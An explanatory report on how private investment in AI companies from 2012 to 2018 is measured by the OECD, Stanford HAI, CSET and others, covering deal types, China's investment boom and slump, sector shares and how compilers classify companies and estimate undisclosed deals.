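# Private investment in AI companies, 2012 to 2018, and what it shows about research progress

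## What funding figures measure, and three ways to read them

Private investment in AI companies is the money that outside investors pay for shares in firms that build artificial intelligence and are not listed on a stock exchange. The yearly sum grew several-fold between 2012 and 2018, and has grown far more since. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts venture capital, one part of this investment, at about $8.3 billion worldwide in 2012 and $258.7 billion in 2025. Such totals are less closely connected to research than people assume when they cite them as a sign, or sometimes as the cause, of rapid progress in AI research.

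The yearly totals are sums of deal prices. When an investor buys part or all of a company and the price becomes public, a commercial database such as Crunchbase, Preqin or Quid records the payment. The people who publish the yearly figure then add up these payments. A payment is counted because it bought ownership, regardless of how the company used the money or whether the company received it at all.

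### One company's money, from founding to sale

Suppose two radiologists and a programmer start a company called Tarn in 2013 to write software that finds tumours in X-ray images. The amounts below are imaginary, but the order of events follows the typical start-up cycle described in *Venture Capital Operations and Regulation* (2023), a briefing from the US Congressional Research Service.

At first Tarn runs on the founders' savings and a $500,000 government research grant. The grant may well pay for the company's most original science, but funding totals exclude it because it buys no shares.

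In 2014 Tarn raises $2 million in a seed round, usually a company's first funding round. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), defines a funding round in its glossary as an occasion on which a company raises money from investors on the same or similar terms within a set period. Tarn's investors are a small fund and a few "angels", wealthy people who invest their own money. Nobody can yet say what Tarn is worth, so the investors use a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares at the next round. The $2 million still counts towards the totals, because Quid's definition of private investment, reprinted in the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), covers newly issued debt as well as newly issued shares.

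Tarn first raises venture capital in 2015, in its Series A round. A venture capital fund pools money from investors such as pension funds and endowments and buys holdings in young companies. It typically lasts at least ten years, and its managers expect some of the companies to fail and hope that a few will return many times the amount invested. One such fund pays Tarn $10 million for new shares, after agreeing that the company is worth $30 million before the investment. The fund now owns 25 percent of Tarn ($10 million of $40 million). Newspapers may call Tarn a $40 million company, but a funding total should include only the $10 million the fund paid.

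Tarn raises another $30 million in a Series B round in 2016, again by selling new shares, and probably spends most of it on salespeople. According to the OECD, seed money typically pays for proof of concept and model development, the next rounds for turning the model into a product and finding customers, and late rounds for entering new markets and preparing for a sale or listing. Late rounds are also much larger. In 2025 the average early-stage AI deal was about $11.8 million and the average later-stage deal was $131 million. So the largest sums usually have the weakest connection to research, except at companies that train very large models, where computing power is a research cost.

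In 2017 a maker of hospital equipment buys 10 percent of Tarn for $20 million from the founders and seed investors, who want some cash. Quid calls this a minority stake. In the ordinary sense, the term covers any holding below half of a company, including the one the venture fund got in 2015, but Quid uses it only for purchases of existing ownership. Tarn receives none of the $20 million, but the money still counts toward the AI Index's "corporate investment", the broadest of the published totals, which combines private investment, minority stakes, acquisitions and public offerings.

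Hospitals are now paying for the software, and Tarn spends $6 million of that revenue on its own researchers. This is internal R&D, meaning research and development that a company funds itself. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the standard guide for statisticians, counts work as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Of all Tarn's spending, this $6 million is the most clearly devoted to research, but no deal database includes it.

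In one of two possible outcomes in 2018, a technology company buys all of Tarn for $400 million. As the SEC's *Exit Strategies and Liquidity* explains, the buyer gives existing investors cash, its own stock or a mixture in exchange for their shares. The $400 million therefore goes to the shareholders, and Tarn again receives nothing. The equipment maker collects $40 million for its tenth, so the corporate total now includes two payments for the same shares. Any later spending by the new owner on Tarn's laboratory is the owner's internal R&D.

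The other ending is an initial public offering, or IPO, the first sale of a company's shares to the public. Tarn sells $80 million of new shares and keeps the proceeds, minus the bankers' fees. Early investors sell $40 million of their existing shares in the same offering and keep that money. According to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, most large IPOs consist only of new shares, so this mixed case is less common.

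| Payment | Amount ($ million) | Tarn receives | In "private investment"? | In "corporate investment"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government grant, 2013 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | No |
| Seed round, 2014 | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Series A, 2015 | 10 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Series B, 2016 | 30 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Minority stake, 2017 | 20 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Research paid from sales, 2017 | 6 | Its own money | No | No |
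| *Either* acquisition, 2018 | 400 | 0 | No | Yes |
| *Or* public offering, 2018 | 120 | 80 | No | Yes |

If Tarn is acquired, it adds $462 million to corporate investment over its life, of which the company itself receives $42 million, or 9 percent. If it goes public, it adds $182 million and receives $122 million of that, or 67 percent. Its software and researchers are the same in both cases. Private investment in the narrow sense is $42 million either way, which makes it the better guide to what companies could spend.

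### What else the totals take in, and what they leave out

Tarn had no dealings with private equity funds. According to the SEC's *Starting a Private Fund* (2024), these funds also pool investors' money, but they typically take control of older companies, often with borrowed money, whereas venture funds typically take minority holdings in start-ups. The distinction isn't sharp, and many people treat venture capital as a branch of private equity. It matters here because publishers include different kinds of deals in their totals. The OECD series covers only venture capital. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds up venture capital, private equity, and mergers and acquisitions, so its total would include Tarn's sale but not its public offering.

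All of these series omit internal R&D, government grants, and capital spending on items such as data centres. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) warns that the CSET figures therefore understate total spending on AI. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related capital formation in the European Union alone could have reached €294 billion in 2023, well over twice the worldwide venture capital total for that year.

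Quid's definitions allow a government that buys shares to count as an investor. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest edition of the same annual report, cautions that its Quid figures do not account for China's government guidance funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

### Why 2012, and what counts as progress

The period starts in 2012 because of a research result. That autumn, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Programs had to name the object in each picture. The three used deep learning, which trains a neural network with many layers of simple computing units on examples, and beat the runner-up by more than ten percentage points. Neural networks were decades old, but this result persuaded much of the field,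 and soon many investors, that they worked. The period ends in 2018, just before the AI Index begins separately counting investment in generative AI, the systems that produce text and images.

Research progress means new methods and better measured performance of AI systems, as distinct from sales, adoption or company value. It has no single unit. Benchmark scores, which are results on fixed tests like the ImageNet contest, can be compared from year to year until the best systems approach full marks and their scores become too close to distinguish them. New methods are closer to what researchers mean by progress, but nobody has a good way to count them. Papers and patents are easy to count, and the AI Index opened its 2021 report with journal articles, conference papers, patents and preprints. But the 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind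 today's language models, counts as only one among many thousands.

Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is the most convenient measure of progress to plot but perhaps the most misleading here, because it is an input to research that companies buy. Anyone who measures progress by training compute will find that it correlates with funding, in part because the funding pays for the compute.

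### Three readings of a rising total

A rising investment total could work as a gauge of how the technology is doing, because investors see unpublished results, question the engineers, and lose money when they misjudge. Stanford HAI gives a careful version of this view, writing that investment "provides a signal of the technology's broader economic trajectory". This claim is limited to economics, and a method can earn more every year long after research on it has stalled. In the same passage, Stanford HAI also attributes the growing sums to the rising cost of developing and deploying AI.

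If investment indicates research progress, the two should speed up and slow down at roughly the same time, and the branches of AI with the largest technical gains should attract the most new money. AI funding should also move differently from funding for other start-ups, or it would only reflect investors' general mood. An indicator does not affect what it measures, so research would carry on as before if a rise in interest rates cut funding.

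A stronger claim is that the money causes the progress. CSET's 2020 study of AI investment begins: "The private sector drives progress in artificial intelligence." CSET argues that governments once led in strategic technologies and supported the early work on AI techniques, but now mostly rely on companies for advances. "Private sector" is a much wider term than anything in a deal database, since it includes the laboratories of the large technology firms, and CSET says it measures only one aspect of commercial activity. The OECD credits venture capital investors specifically with speeding up recent advances, by paying in advance for the development, training and deployment of costly systems, but it traces the scientific foundations to decades of government-funded research. Part of the OECD's case also concerns the spread of AI products, which can accelerate without any new science.

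On this view, progress should follow the money after a delay long enough to hire people and train models, and it should come disproportionately from the companies that raised the money. Most importantly, the pace of research should change when funding changes for reasons unrelated to AI. If a pension fund invests more in venture capital because of a new tax rule, the fields that receive the extra money should later advance faster than similar fields that did not.

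Investment may instead follow breakthroughs that have already happened, along with whatever else is in fashion. None of these organisations argues for this reading outright, but all except Stanford HAI provide some evidence for it. The OECD notes that investment markets are cyclical and that AI funding has risen and fallen with waves of breakthroughs before. Venture capital for generative AI firms rose from $2.8 billion in 2022 to $15.3 billion in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026) lists interest rates and investor sentiment among the factors that affect the totals but aren't specific to AI. CSET found that China's AI market roughly quintupled between 2015 and 2017 and then fell almost to its 2015 level, in line with the broader market.

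If investors are reacting to research progress, breakthroughs should come before increases in funding. AI funding should also rise and fall with venture capital as a whole, and a collapse in funding should do little harm to research. Some of the growth should come from companies relabelling themselves as AI companies. Quid identifies AI companies by searching business descriptions and websites for phrases such as "machine learning", so a company can be added to the total after changing the wording on its website.

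Under all three readings, funding and progress both rise between 2012 and 2018, so a chart showing both rising cannot be used to choose among them. The order of events helps more, but only partly, because the readings can be true in turn. A breakthrough attracts money, the money buys computing power, and the computing power helps produce the next breakthrough. In that loop, progress comes both before and after funding. Changes in funding that began outside AI are more informative, because research should respond to them only if money drives progress.

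## How much was invested, 2012 to 2018

Checking whether investment signals, causes or follows research progress requires yearly figures, but no agreed set exists. Several organisations have published totals for some or all of the years from 2012 to 2018, and their figures for 2018 range from about $22 billion to about $80 billion. They agree much more closely on how investment grew, which was fairly steadily until 2016 and then much faster in 2017.

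### The main series

The most complete and broadest series is the corporate investment total in the 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index. The total in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* covers only start-ups that received more than $400,000.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* uses Crunchbase data on start-ups founded after 2000. The OECD calls its total "private equity" investment, which here means any purchase of shares in a start-up, including by venture capital funds. VentureBeat (2020) reported a separate count by CB Insights, which sells a deal database, and Xie (2018), in *Venture capital investment in AI doubled to US$12 billion in 2017*, reported another by the accounting firm KPMG.

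The OECD also publishes a venture capital series based on data from Preqin. A 2021 summary of the series, *A sharp increase in AI-related venture capitalist investments could transform global economies*, put the total for 2012 below $3 billion. The 2026 edition of the series puts it at $8.3 billion, partly because Preqin keeps adding old deals to its database.

| Source | What the total includes | Date of data | Totals ($ billion) |
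|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, from Quid | Private investment, minority stakes, acquisitions, public offerings | 2025 | 14.57 (2013), 19.04 (2014), 25.43 (2015), 33.82 (2016), 53.72 (2017), 79.62 (2018) |
| AI Index, 2019 edition, from CAPIQ, Crunchbase and Quid | Investment in start-ups that received over $400,000 | November 2019 | 1.3 (2010), 40.4 (2018) |
| OECD, from Crunchbase | Share purchases in start-ups founded after 2000 | July 2018 | About 8 (2016), 16 (2017), over 50 (2011 to mid-2018) |
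| VentureBeat, from CB Insights | Funding of AI start-ups | January 2020 | 16.8 (2017), 22.1 (2018) |
| Xie, from KPMG | Venture capital | 2018 | About 6 (2016), 12 (2017) |
| OECD summary of 2021, from Preqin | Venture capital | April 2021 | Under 3 (2012), close to 75 (2020) |
| OECD, 2026 edition, from Preqin | Venture capital | January 2026 | 8.3 (2012) |

Between 2013 and 2018 the Stanford HAI total grew 5.5-fold, or about 40 percent a year. It rose by 31 to 34 percent each year through 2016, then by 59 percent in 2017 and 48 percent in 2018. Investment in 2017 and 2018 made up 59 percent of the six-year total. The OECD's Crunchbase figures and KPMG's figures both show investment doubling in 2017, so the jump that year doesn't depend on acquisitions or on how Quid chooses companies.

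The AI Index's 2019 figures imply faster growth over a longer period. Investment rose from $1.3 billion to $40.4 billion in eight years, a 31-fold increase, or about 54 percent a year compounded. Yet the AI Index reports average annual growth of "over 48%" for those years. A simple average of the yearly rates can't explain the gap, because it is never lower than the compound rate. The 48 percent may cover a shorter period.

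A growth rate that starts from such a small sum depends heavily on the starting figure. If investment was $3 billion in 2012, it grew about 50 percent a year to reach the OECD's 2020 total of close to $75 billion. With the revised 2012 figure of $8.3 billion, the rate is about 32 percent, although Preqin has probably added deals to 2020 as well.

Some of the growth in AI investment reflected growth in venture capital as a whole. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) found that US venture funding of AI start-ups rose 4.5-fold between 2013 and 2017, while venture funding of all US start-ups rose 2.08-fold. AI funding would therefore have doubled even if it had only kept pace with the market. The number of active US AI start-ups with venture backing rose 2.1-fold between January 2015 and January 2018, compared with 1.3-fold for all venture-backed start-ups.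 AI did grow faster than the market, as we would expect if investors were responding to something about the technology, but the headline growth rate overstates the difference.

For this reason, AI's share of the market is a better guide. The OECD found that AI start-ups attracted 3 percent of worldwide investment in start-ups in 2011 and about 12 percent in the first half of 2018. The US think tank ITIF (2022) used the OECD's Preqin series, in which the share was about 3 percent in 2012 and already 15 percent in 2016. The levels differ between the two databases, but AI's share at least quadrupled in both.

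### More deals, and far larger ones

Using Crunchbase data, the OECD counted fewer than 200 investments in AI start-ups in 2011 and more than 1,400 in 2017. Over the same period, the count rose from 130 to about 800 for US companies and from about 30 to about 350 for companies in the European Union.

The number of newly funded AI companies grew more slowly than total investment. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that reprints AI Index data, reports 495 newly funded AI companies worldwide in 2013 and 1,234 in 2018, a 2.5-fold rise. Total investment, on Stanford HAI's broad measure, rose 5.5-fold over the same period. In 2015 the number of newly funded companies rose only from 568 to 572, while total investment grew by a third.

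Much of the difference comes from the size of deals. According to the OECD, close to 90 percent of reported deals in 2012 and 2013 were worth less than $10 million, and none was worth more than $100 million. In 2017, more than 20 percent exceeded $10 million and almost 3 percent exceeded $100 million. In the first half of 2018, 40 percent exceeded $10 million and 4.4 percent exceeded $100 million.

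Deals above $100 million, often called mega-deals, made up 4.4 percent of deals but 66 percent of the money invested in that half-year, so the average mega-deal was roughly forty times as large as the average smaller one. CB Insights' figures show a weaker tendency toward larger deals. From 2017 to 2018, the number of deals rose by about 12 percent and the average deal size by about 18 percent.

When investment is this concentrated, the total depends mostly on how much a few dozen companies raise. The largest deal of 2017 in the OECD's data was a $3 billion investment in Toutiao, a Chinese service that uses AI to recommend news and other content to each user. Toutiao received almost a fifth of the OECD's world total for the year. Without that deal, investment would have grown by roughly 60 percent in 2017 instead of doubling. Our World in Data warns that a few very large deals can also cause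 big swings from year to year in CSET's series.

The OECD attributes the larger deals to maturing AI technology and investor strategies. That may be right, but its figures suggest that large deals weren't peculiar to AI. In 2017, AI companies raised less per deal on average than start-ups in general: $13.2 million against $22 million in the United States, $5.5 million against $10 million in the European Union, and about $150 million against $200 million in China. It would be hard to infer much about the state of AI from deal size alone.

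### Where the money went

Between 2011 and mid-2018, US companies received about two-thirds of the money that the OECD counted, and Chinese companies received 21 percent. Companies in the United States, China and the European Union together received more than 93 percent. The EU's share rose from 1 percent in 2013 to 8 percent in 2017. More than half of the investment in EU companies went to the United Kingdom, then still a member, and most of the rest went to Germany and France.

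Israel received 3 percent of the world total and Canada 1.6 percent. The AI Index ranked Israel first for AI investment per person, followed by Singapore and Iceland. AI also made up an unusually large share of investment in Israeli start-ups, rising from 5 percent in 2011 to 25 percent in early 2018. Driverless-vehicle companies received half of Israel's AI investment in 2017.

In the year to July 2019, Chinese AI start-ups raised about three times as much on average as American ones. The AI Index counted 1,749 funded AI start-ups in the United States, which raised $19.8 billion, an average of $11.3 million each. China had 486, which raised $16.6 billion, an average of $34.1 million each. Europe had 993, which raised $4.6 billion.

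The AI Index's Chinese average is far below the OECD's $150 million, although the AI Index averaged over companies and the OECD over deals. The most likely reason is that the OECD's source, Crunchbase, missed most small Chinese deals. The OECD found only about 60 Chinese AI deals in 2017, which is hard to reconcile with 486 funded companies soon afterwards.

### China's boom and fall

China is the only large market where AI investment rose steeply and then collapsed within a few years. In the OECD's Crunchbase data, Chinese companies received 3 percent of worldwide AI investment in 2015 and 36 percent in 2017. The South China Morning Post's *China’s AI start-ups are closing more funding deals* (2020) reported CB Insights figures in which China's 2017 share was higher, at 48 percent of the world total, compared with 38 percent for the United States.

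By CB Insights' count, Chinese start-ups raised about $4.7 billion in 2018 and $2.9 billion in 2019. China's share of the firm's world total fell to 21 percent and then 11 percent. Funding for American start-ups rose from $13.3 billion to $17 billion over the same two years, so investors had not lost interest in AI everywhere.

CSET's *Tracking AI Investment* shows that investment in Chinese AI companies rose fivefold from 2015 to a peak in 2017, then fell. Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, by CSET researcher Zachary Arnold, reports that these companies attracted $5.4 billion of disclosed investment in 2019, 71 percent more than in 2015. Together, the two sources imply totals of about $3.2 billion in 2015 and roughly $16 billion in 2017, so investment fell by about two-thirds after the peak. Arnold describes the change from 2015 to 2019 as little net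 growth, which is fair only in comparison with other countries, such as the US, where investment rose by 194 percent.

The number of deals in Chinese AI companies more than quadrupled between 2015 and 2019. Investors were still funding these companies but making fewer very large investments.

CSET's figures also cast doubt on the OECD's starting figure of 3 percent for China's share of the world total. If Chinese companies received $3.2 billion in 2015, they received more than a third as much as American companies, which doesn't fit with so small a share. CSET also counted acquisitions, which it found lowers China's share, so the mismatch would be even larger without them. The OECD's rise from 3 to 36 percent is therefore probably exaggerated, and CSET's fivefold increase is the safer figure to quote.

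The sources differ on when Chinese investment began to fall. CSET and CB Insights both show a drop in 2018. The OECD's 2021 summary, using Preqin data, shows investment high in both 2017 and 2018 and slumping only in 2019. The AI Index found China close to parity with the United States in 2018, because a few Chinese firms received exceptionally large sums. Including or leaving out a handful of deals can move the peak by a year. The date of the peak matters to anyone using the Chinese slump to test whether research slows after investment falls.

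Chris Lai of the Beijing investment firm Shunwei Capital told the South China Morning Post that investors had become much more cautious, especially after the second half of 2018, when "we sensed a bubble". He added that most AI projects had not performed strongly. The broader Chinese downturn that CSET noted may also have contributed to the slump, and it is the only one of these possible causes that began outside AI.

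### Driverless cars and other sectors

Driverless-vehicle companies received less than 5 percent of the AI investment counted by the OECD until 2015, 23 percent in 2017 and 30 percent by mid-2018. The increase came almost entirely from larger deals. Investors made 87 deals with these companies in 2016 and 95 in 2017, but the average US deal grew from $20 million in 2016 to nearly $200 million in the first half of 2018.

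Two companies with close ties to carmakers account for much of the increase. Ford invested $1 billion in Argo AI in 2017, which would be more than a quarter of the sector's investment that year if the database recorded the whole sum at once. In 2018 Cruise, which General Motors owned, received $3.35 billion from the Japanese company SoftBank, according to the OECD. The database entries don't show how much research this money paid for, but they look more like an industry paying for its own development work through outside companies than like ordinary start-up funding.

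The AI Index also ranked driverless vehicles first, but with a much smaller share of the total, 9.9 percent ($7.7 billion). It describes this as investment "over the last year", but a note to its chart gives the period as January 2018 to October 2019. The note must be right, because $7.7 billion is 9.9 percent of about $78 billion, the sum of the AI Index's totals for 2018 and most of 2019.

A longer period and a different list of companies may explain part of the gap with the OECD's 30 percent. The AI Index also split the market into 36 narrower categories. The OECD's Preqin data, which group driverless vehicles with related transport technology, are closer to the higher figure. This category received 30 percent of the venture capital invested in US AI companies from 2012 to 2020, and 41 percent of that invested in Chinese ones.

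After driverless vehicles, the AI Index's largest categories were drugs and cancer therapy ($4.7 billion), facial recognition ($4.7 billion), video content ($3.6 billion), and fraud detection and finance ($3.1 billion). These five categories, including driverless vehicles, received only about 30 percent of the money.

Investors also favoured different uses of AI in different countries. According to Arnold's figures for 2015 to 2019, security and biometrics (including facial recognition) received 13 percent of disclosed AI investment in China, 7 percent in the United States and 4 percent elsewhere. In the EU, venture capital went mainly to media and marketing, business services and finance. Companies that focused on military or government uses received 1 percent or less of private investment everywhere.

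All these categories describe what companies sold, so they are hard to match with branches of research. Driverless cars and facial recognition both rely on computer vision, the branch that the ImageNet result of 2012 transformed, so investors may well have been following technical gains there. But the investment data of the time gave no sign that language was the branch about to advance fastest. In the year to July 2019, two years after Google's researchers published the transformer, text analytics companies made up 4.2 percent of the AI start-ups that received funding, slightly less than fashion and retail technology companies at 4.7 percent. These are shares of companies, not of money, and some companies in other categories surely worked on language too.

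### 2018 compared with 2025

The sums were modest by later standards. Stanford HAI put corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion in 2025, more than seven times the 2018 figure. Investment grew by an average of about 33 percent a year over those seven years, somewhat slower than between 2013 and 2018, and it fell 44 percent between 2021 and 2023. Mega-deals made up 73 percent of AI venture capital in 2025, according to the OECD, not much more than their 66 percent share of start-up investment in early 2018. But the largest deals were far bigger. In March 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round, almost exactly what the AI Index had counted for all AI start-ups worldwide in 2018.

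## How the totals are compiled, and why they disagree

Every published total for AI investment is compiled in much the same way. A compiler takes deals from a commercial database, picks out the AI companies, decides which kinds of deal to count, sometimes sets a minimum size, estimates undisclosed amounts, and revises the series as late reports arrive. Careful compilers can make different choices at every step, which is why their totals for 2018 differ so much.

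| Series | Source of deals | How a company qualifies as AI | Deals counted | Minimum funding | Undisclosed amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Crunchbase | Crunchbase category or keywords | Share purchases in start-ups founded after 2000 | None stated | Average of deals under $10 million |
| OECD, 2021 and 2026 | Preqin | Preqin category or keywords | Venture capital | None stated | Median of similar deals |
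| AI Index, 2019 | CapIQ and Crunchbase, through Quid | Four search terms | Private investment | $400,000 | Left out |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 | Quid | Search terms | Private investment, acquisitions, minority stakes, public offerings | $1.5 million (private investment) | Left out |
| CSET, 2020 | Crunchbase and Refinitiv | Deliberately broad tests | Venture capital, private equity, acquisitions | None stated | Estimates from similar deals |

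### Collecting the deals

The databases differ in what they cover. Crunchbase, launched in 2007, covers companies of every kind and held more than 500,000 entries from 199 countries by mid-2018. Preqin, founded in 2003, specialises in private equity deals and the funds behind them. Quid starts from CapIQ, a financial database, and adds companies from Crunchbase that CapIQ lacks, which brings in more early-stage firms.

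Companies supply some of Crunchbase's data themselves, and the OECD lists the reliability of this self-reporting among its caveats. It is partly reassured by a study in which Breschi, Lassébie and Menon compared Crunchbase with other sources and found consistent patterns for China and most OECD countries, though not for Japan or Korea.

A database can capture a country's overall pattern and still miss many of its AI deals. The OECD, using Crunchbase alone, found about 60 Chinese AI deals in 2017. CSET added data from Refinitiv, a financial data company, and its figures in the Brookings article imply about 70 Chinese deals as early as 2015 and 297 in 2019. CSET also counted acquisitions and defined AI companies more broadly, so the extra database explains only part of the difference. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, which continues CSET's series, now relies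 on Crunchbase alone and warns of gaps, especially for companies with a low public profile.

### Deciding which companies are AI companies

For its 2019 total, the OECD started with 2,436 companies that Crunchbase had categorized as "artificial intelligence". It then added 689 companies, 22 percent of the combined list, because their short descriptions contained an AI keyword. The keywords included general terms ("machine learning"), techniques ("neural network"), and uses ("virtual assistant", "autonomous vehicles").

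The last of these probably mattered a good deal, because driverless-vehicle companies made up a large part of the OECD's total. Quid's search for the 2019 AI Index used only four terms: "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" and "deep learning". A driverless-car company whose description mentioned only vehicles and sensors could be counted in the OECD's total but not in Quid's. This may be one reason the AI Index gave the sector a much smaller share.

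The search for the AI Index found about 7,500 companies, but Quid's software can analyse at most 7,000 at once, so an algorithm kept the 7,000 whose text seemed most relevant. The other 500 or so presumably had the weakest connection to AI, so excluding them may have reduced the dollar total only slightly, but the cut-off came from the software's limit and not from any definition of AI.

The OECD depends much less on keywords when it uses Preqin's data. According to *OECD.AI data from partners*, a methods note covering 2012 to 2020, Preqin's staff manually categorised the companies that received 84 percent of the money. OECD staff categorised another 2 percent by hand, and the remaining 14 percent was categorised using keywords. The note defines an AI start-up as a private company that develops and supplies AI systems or parts of them, or whose products "rely significantly" on such systems.

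CSET calls any definition of an AI company inherently subjective. Its series uses a broad one so that it also includes small companies in small countries. According to CSET's criteria as reproduced on Baselight, a site that hosts public datasets, a company can qualify through keywords, Crunchbase's AI tag, or a link to AI papers or patents. Only the last criterion concerns research, and a company can qualify without meeting it.

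Classifying companies by keyword still causes problems in recent data. The OECD puts venture capital for generative AI companies at $35.3 billion in 2025, while Stanford HAI puts private investment in them at $170.9 billion. OpenAI alone raised $40 billion in March of that year, more than the OECD's total, so the OECD's search cannot have assigned the full round to generative AI. Much of the missing money may be in the OECD's category for IT infrastructure and hosting, which took in $109.3 billion in 2025 and includes AI model developers such as Anthropic and Mistral.

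#### Toutiao and the companies that use AI

The OECD's totals depend heavily on the second half of its definition, which covers companies that rely significantly on AI. The largest "AI" deal of 2017, a $3 billion investment in Toutiao, qualified because Toutiao used a recommendation system to choose what news to show each user. By then, most large internet companies, including search engines and online shops, also relied significantly on AI. Toutiao's investors were buying part of a media business, and the database entry doesn't show how much of the $3 billion was for its AI.

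Including Toutiao greatly increases China's apparent share of investment. Chinese companies received 36 percent of the OECD's $16 billion total for 2017, or about $5.8 billion, and Toutiao accounted for more than half of that. Without Toutiao, China's share of the world total would have been about 21 percent. The AI Index's 2019 data on public offerings include an even larger case, the 2014 listing of the online retailer Alibaba.

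Daria Mehra, who presented Quid's investment data at a workshop recorded in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), urged researchers to separate companies that produce new AI from those that apply it. She suggested combining company filings, earnings calls, patents, news and other sources to find out what each company does. None of the series in the table makes that separation. It matters a great deal for judging research progress, because a company that buys an existing image-recognition system and sells it to shops may be a good investment without advancing image recognition.

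#### Companies that use the word

Some companies labelled as AI companies may use little AI. The OECD warned in 2019 that start-ups might increasingly classify themselves as AI companies because investors were interested in AI. In the same year MMC Ventures, a London investment firm, reviewed European companies described as AI start-ups and found no evidence of AI in a large minority of them. A lack of public evidence doesn't prove that a company has no AI, but it suggests that the label alone was a poor guide to whether a company used it.

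The effect on growth rates is harder to judge than the effect on the yearly totals. If a constant fraction of the money went to mislabelled companies, the totals would all be too high but would still grow at the right rate. Relabelling exaggerates growth only if it becomes more common, as the OECD feared. A review of one year's companies can't show whether it did, so someone would have to apply the same test to the companies of 2012 and of 2018.

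### Choosing deal types and a minimum size

The OECD removed secondary stock purchases, mergers and add-ons (acquisitions by companies that investors already own) from the Preqin data, because the money in such deals goes to other investors, not the start-up. This removed only 393 of the 20,942 AI deals that Preqin recorded from 2012 to 2020, less than 2 percent, because the OECD was already working with venture capital data.

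The choice matters far more when the starting data include sales of whole companies. The AI Index found that private investment made up 92 percent of AI deals in 2019 but only about half of the money. Acquisitions were just over 4 percent of deals. Adding acquisitions and public offerings can therefore roughly double the total while adding relatively few deals.

Minimum funding thresholds can greatly reduce the number of companies counted, but they have little effect on the total invested. The AI Index's threshold of $400,000 in 2019, and Stanford HAI's current one of $1.5 million, apply to all the money a company has raised over about a decade. If the higher threshold excluded 1,000 companies that had each raised just under $1.5 million, the total would fall by less than $1.5 billion over all those years, which is small compared with tens of billions a year. The 2019 edition found more than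 3,000 AI companies that received funding in 2018, whereas the newer data show 1,234 *newly* funded that year. These counts measure different things, so the threshold explains only some of the gap, and the counts can't be combined into one series.

### Filling in the amounts nobody disclosed

Investors often announce a deal without saying how much they invested. A compiler can count such a deal as zero, which understates the total, or estimate the amount from similar deals, which is called imputation. The estimate depends heavily on which deals the compiler treats as similar.

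Suppose a country had 100 AI deals in one year, and 26 of them had no published amount, the same proportion as in the OECD's Crunchbase data. Of the 74 disclosed deals, 60 are small and average $2.5 million, 12 average $30 million, and two are worth $250 million each. The disclosed deals add up to $1,010 million.

| Rule for the 26 missing amounts | Value given to each ($ million) | Amount added ($ million) | Country's total ($ million) |
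|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0 | 0 | 1,010 |
| Average of deals under $10 million | 2.5 | 65 | 1,075 |
| Median of all disclosed deals, here about $3 million | 3 | 78 | 1,088 |
| Average of all disclosed deals | 13.6 | 355 | 1,365 |

The OECD's 2019 estimate followed the second rule, using deals from the same country and period but excluding larger ones, because their amounts are more likely to be public. The imputed amounts make up 6 percent of the total in the example, about the same as in the OECD's real data from 2011 to mid-2018. The OECD thought its figure might be too low. If just one of the hidden deals in the example were worth $250 million, the rule would leave out $247.5 million of it, almost four times the total it added for all 26 deals.

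When a deal in the Preqin series has no reported amount, the OECD fills in the median for deals from the same country, year and funding stage. Amounts were missing for 18 percent of US deals and 63 percent of Chinese deals between 2012 and 2020, but filling them in raised the US total by only 5 percent and the Chinese total by only 11 percent.

If the undisclosed Chinese deals were as large on average as the disclosed ones, they would add about 170 percent to the disclosed total instead of 11 percent. That is unlikely, for the reason the OECD gives, but the true figure could be well above 11 percent. Comparisons between China and the United States call for caution because the evidence for China is much weaker, whichever rule the compiler adopts.

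Stanford HAI evidently includes no estimate for undisclosed deals in its total. It lists 5,505 private investment events in 2025, 324 of them with undisclosed amounts, and an average size of $66.52 million. Multiplying that average by the 5,181 disclosed events gives about $344.6 billion, which matches its published total of $344.66 billion apart from rounding. Only 6 percent of its events lack an amount, perhaps because the data excludes companies with $1.5 million or less in recorded funding.

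#### Why CSET's estimates are so much larger

CSET's imputation nearly doubles the American total. Its figures for 2019, in millions of dollars, were as follows.

| Country | Disclosed | With estimates | Increase | Growth 2015–2019, disclosed | Growth 2015–2019, with estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25,170 | 47,486 | 89% | 194% | 228% |
| China | 5,446 | 7,165 | 32% | 71% | 102% |
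| Israel | 3,056 | 5,584 | 83% | 1,109% | 1,765% |
| United Kingdom | 1,655 | 2,575 | 56% | 189% | 130% |
| Japan | 510 | 1,574 | 209% | 1,031% | 3,133% |
| Germany | 356 | 802 | 125% | 164% | 95% |
| France | 312 | 505 | 62% | 245% | 94% |

A different formula alone is unlikely to explain why CSET's estimates added $22.3 billion to the US total. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* describes CSET's estimates as medians of similar transactions, which is close to the OECD's rule for Preqin. If CSET's estimates had raised the US total by the same 5 percent as the OECD's, they would have added about $1.3 billion.

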